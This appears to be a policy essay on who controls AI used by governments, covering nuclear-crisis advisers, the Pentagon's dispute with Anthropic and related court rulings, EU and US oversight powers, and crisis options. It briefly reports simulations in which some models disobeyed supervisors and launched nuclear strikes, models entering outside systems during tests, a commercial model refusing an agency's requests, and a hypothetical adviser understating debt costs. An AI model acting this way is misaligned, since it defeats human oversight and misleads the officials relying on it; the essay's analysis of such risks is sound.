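As Payne says, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The results matter more for an AI adviser that draws up the options. In October 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He imposed a naval blockade instead, then helped to end the crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Thirty years later, Americans learned that the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons during the crisis. Kennedy could overrule the Joint Chiefs because he had nearly two weeks and other advisers who proposed alternatives. If he had relied on an adviser that never suggested concessions, he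 might not have considered the deal over Turkey.

A defence ministry could check for this weakness by simulating the same crisis with and without a deadline and counting how often its adviser proposed a concession. It would need a different test for AI systems that can act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

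### Why each side gains if the other keeps humans in charge

Speed is less valuable in nuclear war than on a battlefield. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles are very hard to find, so a state that has them can retaliate days after a surprise attack. People can also consider every possible nuclear launch, because such decisions are extremely rare, whereas an army may have to choose thousands of targets in a week. In the two-state game described earlier, the state that ceded alone gained an advantage. For nuclear launch, that advantage may be close to zero, while the possible loss is enormous.

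A rival's mistake is about as dangerous as one's own. Suppose an automated launch system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of responding to a false alarm, and that a mistake by either side would destroy both. If both states use such systems for 50 years, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent. If only one does, it is about 5 per cent. Each state therefore reduces its own danger as much by persuading its rival to keep people in charge as by doing so itself. Human officers make mistakes too, so the true gain would be smaller, but this shared interest helps explain how Biden and Xi could agree on the principle of human control during a bitter rivalry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that even adversaries can both gain from limits on arms, because one side's loss in war does not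 always equal the other's gain.

This protection depends on the submarines staying hidden. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could find and destroy them, along with mobile missile launchers. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat even superintelligence. If governments came to share the analysts' fear, they would worry that a slow decision could leave them unable to retaliate, and a system like Perimeter would look attractive again.

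Rival states would also gain from mutual restraint with conventional weapons, since neither side wants a border clash that their machines escalate before anyone can intervene. But an army that cheats may win battles by doing so, and its rival would struggle to detect it. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No instrument can show whether a drone needs its operator's approval to attack, because the manufacturer can change that in software. Even limits on things inspectors can count have lapsed. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

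Records might make up for some of this. The Senate committee's draft would require American weapons to store data on how they selected their targets. Two states could agree to show each other such records after a disputed attack, though each would have to trust that the other hadn't altered them.

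## Who can change, stop or switch off the system

A captain may have the right to overrule her ship's targeting software, and a minister may have the right to reject a budget drafted by software, but neither has any power over the software itself. To change an AI system, or to keep it running after a dispute with its developer, a government needs the model's weights. These are the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and everyone else depends on someone who can.

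### What a government gets when it buys a model

Most customers never receive the model's weights. They send questions to a model on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. The developer shapes the model through training, adds filters that block some requests and sets a usage policy that customers must accept. It can also replace the model, retire it or close a customer's account. The customer can write instructions for the model, choose among the settings on offer and stop using the service.

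The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a different arrangement for secret work, which uses Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security agencies. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it before anyone may use it for real work. After that, the copy stays the same, and Anthropic can't see users' questions, alter the model or shut it down. If the Pentagon wants a better version, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the testing starts again.

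Some developers, such as Mistral in France, publish the weights of their models. A government that downloads the weights can run the model for as long as it likes, but it has to find the staff and computers to do so. Published models also usually lag behind the strongest ones.

| How the government gets the model | Can the developer change it or cut it off? | Can the government retrain it? |
|---|---|---|
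| Over the internet | Yes, at any time | Only as far as the developer allows |
| As a fixed copy on secure computers | No, but it can refuse to supply the next version | Usually not without the developer |
| By downloading published weights | No | Yes |

Changing a model is hard even for a government that has its weights. Nobody can reliably find and edit the weights that make an AI adviser favour schools over submarines. A ministry would have to train the model further on examples of what it wanted, then check that nothing else had changed.

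In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem, though the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A finance ministry would also have to wait for its supplier if its AI adviser refused to model a default on the national debt.

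### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people autonomously, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

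At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The judge in California later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

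Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave those that relied on them up to six months to stop. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, set out the department's fuller argument in a memo dated three days after the orders. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. Michael later said that Anthropic had been willing to allow exceptions to its limits, but that officers would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one.

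The government's lawyers eventually dropped the accusation about altering Claude, after Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach a deployed model and the government offered nothing to rebut it. The complaint about phone calls is stronger, because a ship's crew with half a minute to identify a missile can't ring a company in San Francisco. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

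### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused a law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems. It also said the Pentagon is free to choose any AI supplier.

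The Pentagon had also acted under a second law, from 2018, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. This law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also relied on the theoretical possibility that Anthropic could push updates to the software, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor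 that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

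### Who controlled whom

Anthropic had much less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude than Hegseth's talk of a veto suggested. Its two limits were only written terms, which it could not enforce through the software, and it had no direct way to see whether officers followed them. Its main influence came earlier, when it trained the model, and it would have had influence again when the Pentagon wanted the next version.

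The government could drop the supplier but could not change the supplier's model, and the appeals court's ruling does not alter that. Every developer trains its models to refuse some things and prefer others, and in Park's tests, described earlier, the leading commercial models were all rigid. On the majority's reading, a defence secretary could probably exclude almost any of them, but still couldn't buy one without built-in priorities.

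Some agencies dropped Claude much faster than others. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury's staff lost access within a week. These agencies could turn to other suppliers, and they may not yet have depended on AI very much, which would fit the argument about slow adoption. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and was still removing it 204 days later, when the appeals court ruled.

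The government was also soon back in touch with Anthropic. In April, less than two months after Trump wrote that "we don't want it", Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying to defend against cyberattacks. The court in California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it. The judge took this as evidence that officials had never really feared sabotage. She may be right, but competitive pressure would produce the same behaviour, because it is harder to refuse a supplier that has something its competitors lack.

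Pressure on the supplier had limits too. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in other contracts, but the appeals judges noted that its reported value had since risen above $900 billion. A developer that large can afford to refuse the richest customer in the world, and a small country's finance ministry would have even less leverage over it.

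The dispute shows that government control is not the same as human control. The company wanted a person to decide before a weapon kills, and the elected government wanted the freedom to leave that open. Hegseth's objection that unelected executives should not set military policy is a good one, since a company can change its terms of service without voters' consent. But the same objection applies to a defence secretary who settles the question in a contract. Congress could write the two limits into law or publicly reject them, and the supplier would then have much less reason to insist on its own.

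### Democracies that buy from abroad

The United States could threaten Anthropic because the company is American and has American competitors. Other democracies mostly buy from the same few firms but don't have that power over them. Britain has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models in public services, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. Officials call these collaborations, not purchases. Civil servants built Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, but it runs on a model from OpenAI. The government can rewrite the tool, but OpenAI decides how the model behaves and how long to offer it.

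Using several suppliers protects a government if it falls out with one company, but much less if it falls out with Washington and all the suppliers are American. Suppose a European finance ministry uses AI advisers from three Californian companies. If the American president told all three to stop serving it during a trade dispute, the ministry would lose them all at once. A published model running on the ministry's own computers would keep working, so it might be a better backup than a stronger system abroad, even if it were a year out of date. The EU has announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, partly in response to such worries, but ministries will not choose a European model in ordinary times unless it is nearly as good as the foreign ones.

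Foreign suppliers also decide what governments may inspect. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Institute works largely by agreement with the developers.

### What governments may do to a developer

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and restrict their access to the EU market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Act separately places duties on the officials who oversee individual decisions.

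Several companies' models entered real outside systems during tests in 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. These investigations would show how quickly the new powers work.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that AI rules mostly govern particular uses and come too late to affect who holds power over the underlying technology. The Commission's new powers partly answer this criticism because they apply to the model itself. But they work by keeping a model out of Europe, and the Commission can't order a Californian company that dislikes its conditions to keep supplying Europe. The Act also exempts systems that states use only for military purposes or national security, where a rival's progress matters most.

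The United States relies more on promises. On 29 September, commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX became part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the audits. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the accord itself gives the government no power to stop the company.

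*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes letting the government block dangerous training runs. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

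David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes its rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for newcomers. Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If testing cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.25% of a $20 billion budget but 25% of a $200 million one. Lawmakers could address this by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size. The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, because it would slow the leading companies most and give the others time to catch up. Amodei's interest in the rules is a reason to check their wording closely, but it doesn't show whether a government needs the power to block a training run.

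### A line in the sand, and a president who rejects it

Britain also wants other governments to commit to the principle that humans always keep control of AI, which Burnham put to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to 10 Downing Street, he wants countries to agree that people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check developers' work, and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He hopes to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and he admits that the world can't wait that long to act.

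For now Burnham has asked companies to be open with the government and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. A committee of the UK Parliament has asked ministers whether voluntary commitments are still enough or the law should require more.

The warning behind Burnham's speech came from a letter he cited, in which the Institute concluded, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This doesn't show that the techniques will fail, but a government that promises to keep control of such systems is promising something its own experts can't yet tell it how to do.

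In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press (2026) compared this with Burnham's call and reported that the American counterpart of the Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. Trump's position also puts an elected human in charge, and a president can act faster than twenty governments. The order against Anthropic took effect within hours, but the risk assessment it rested on had not yet been written, and the part about the software turned out to be wrong. A president who gets rid of outside testers can still switch systems off, but he will know less about which ones should be switched off.

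### In a crisis

Suppose a run on the currency begins, and a day later the finance ministry finds that its AI adviser has understated the cost of government debt for months. The ministry can't wait for a summit or an audit, so its options depend mainly on what it has kept ready.

| Power | Who could use it | What it would cost against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Move to another system | Any government with a second one ready | The difference in quality between the two |
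| Keep a model off the market | The European Commission | Little, if equally good models remain |
| Block a training run (proposed) | The US government | Little, if its lead is long or its rival also waits |
| Switch off all AI advisers | Any government | Everything the advisers were adding |

Changing to another system is the most practical of these powers. If the second system is three months behind the first, a ministry that switches loses three months of AI progress. A rival is unlikely to notice the difference in a budget, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence, where an attacker with a newer model may find holes that the older one misses. The second system should come from a different developer, to reduce the risk of shared errors.

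The Commission's power to restrict a model is useful against one bad product while others remain available. If officials distrusted all the leading models at once, Europe would have to give them all up while its rivals kept using them, which a government under attack would be very unlikely to do. The Commission would also need time to gather evidence and hear the developer's side. American courts have been willing to let their government act first. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the ban on Claude, partly because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

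Blocking a training run would not interrupt any service that people already use, so in one respect it is the easiest power to use in an emergency. But it gives rivals time to catch up. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a 90-day delay would use up about half the lead, and two in a year would use up all of it, assuming the rival never waited and the delayed company could do nothing useful in the meantime. A government could therefore stop one dangerous project on its own, but it would need the rival's agreement to do so routinely.

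Forcing a developer to keep supplying its system could also help in a crisis, if the developer withdrew a service that hospitals or tax offices needed. Hegseth threatened to do this but never did, so nobody knows whether a court would have allowed it. Most other countries would have no way to make a foreign company obey.

A government can prepare most easily by finding out in advance what would stop working without the system. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the American health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and what might replace it. A ministry could do the same every year, before any dispute, by running on its backup system for a week and recording everything that broke.
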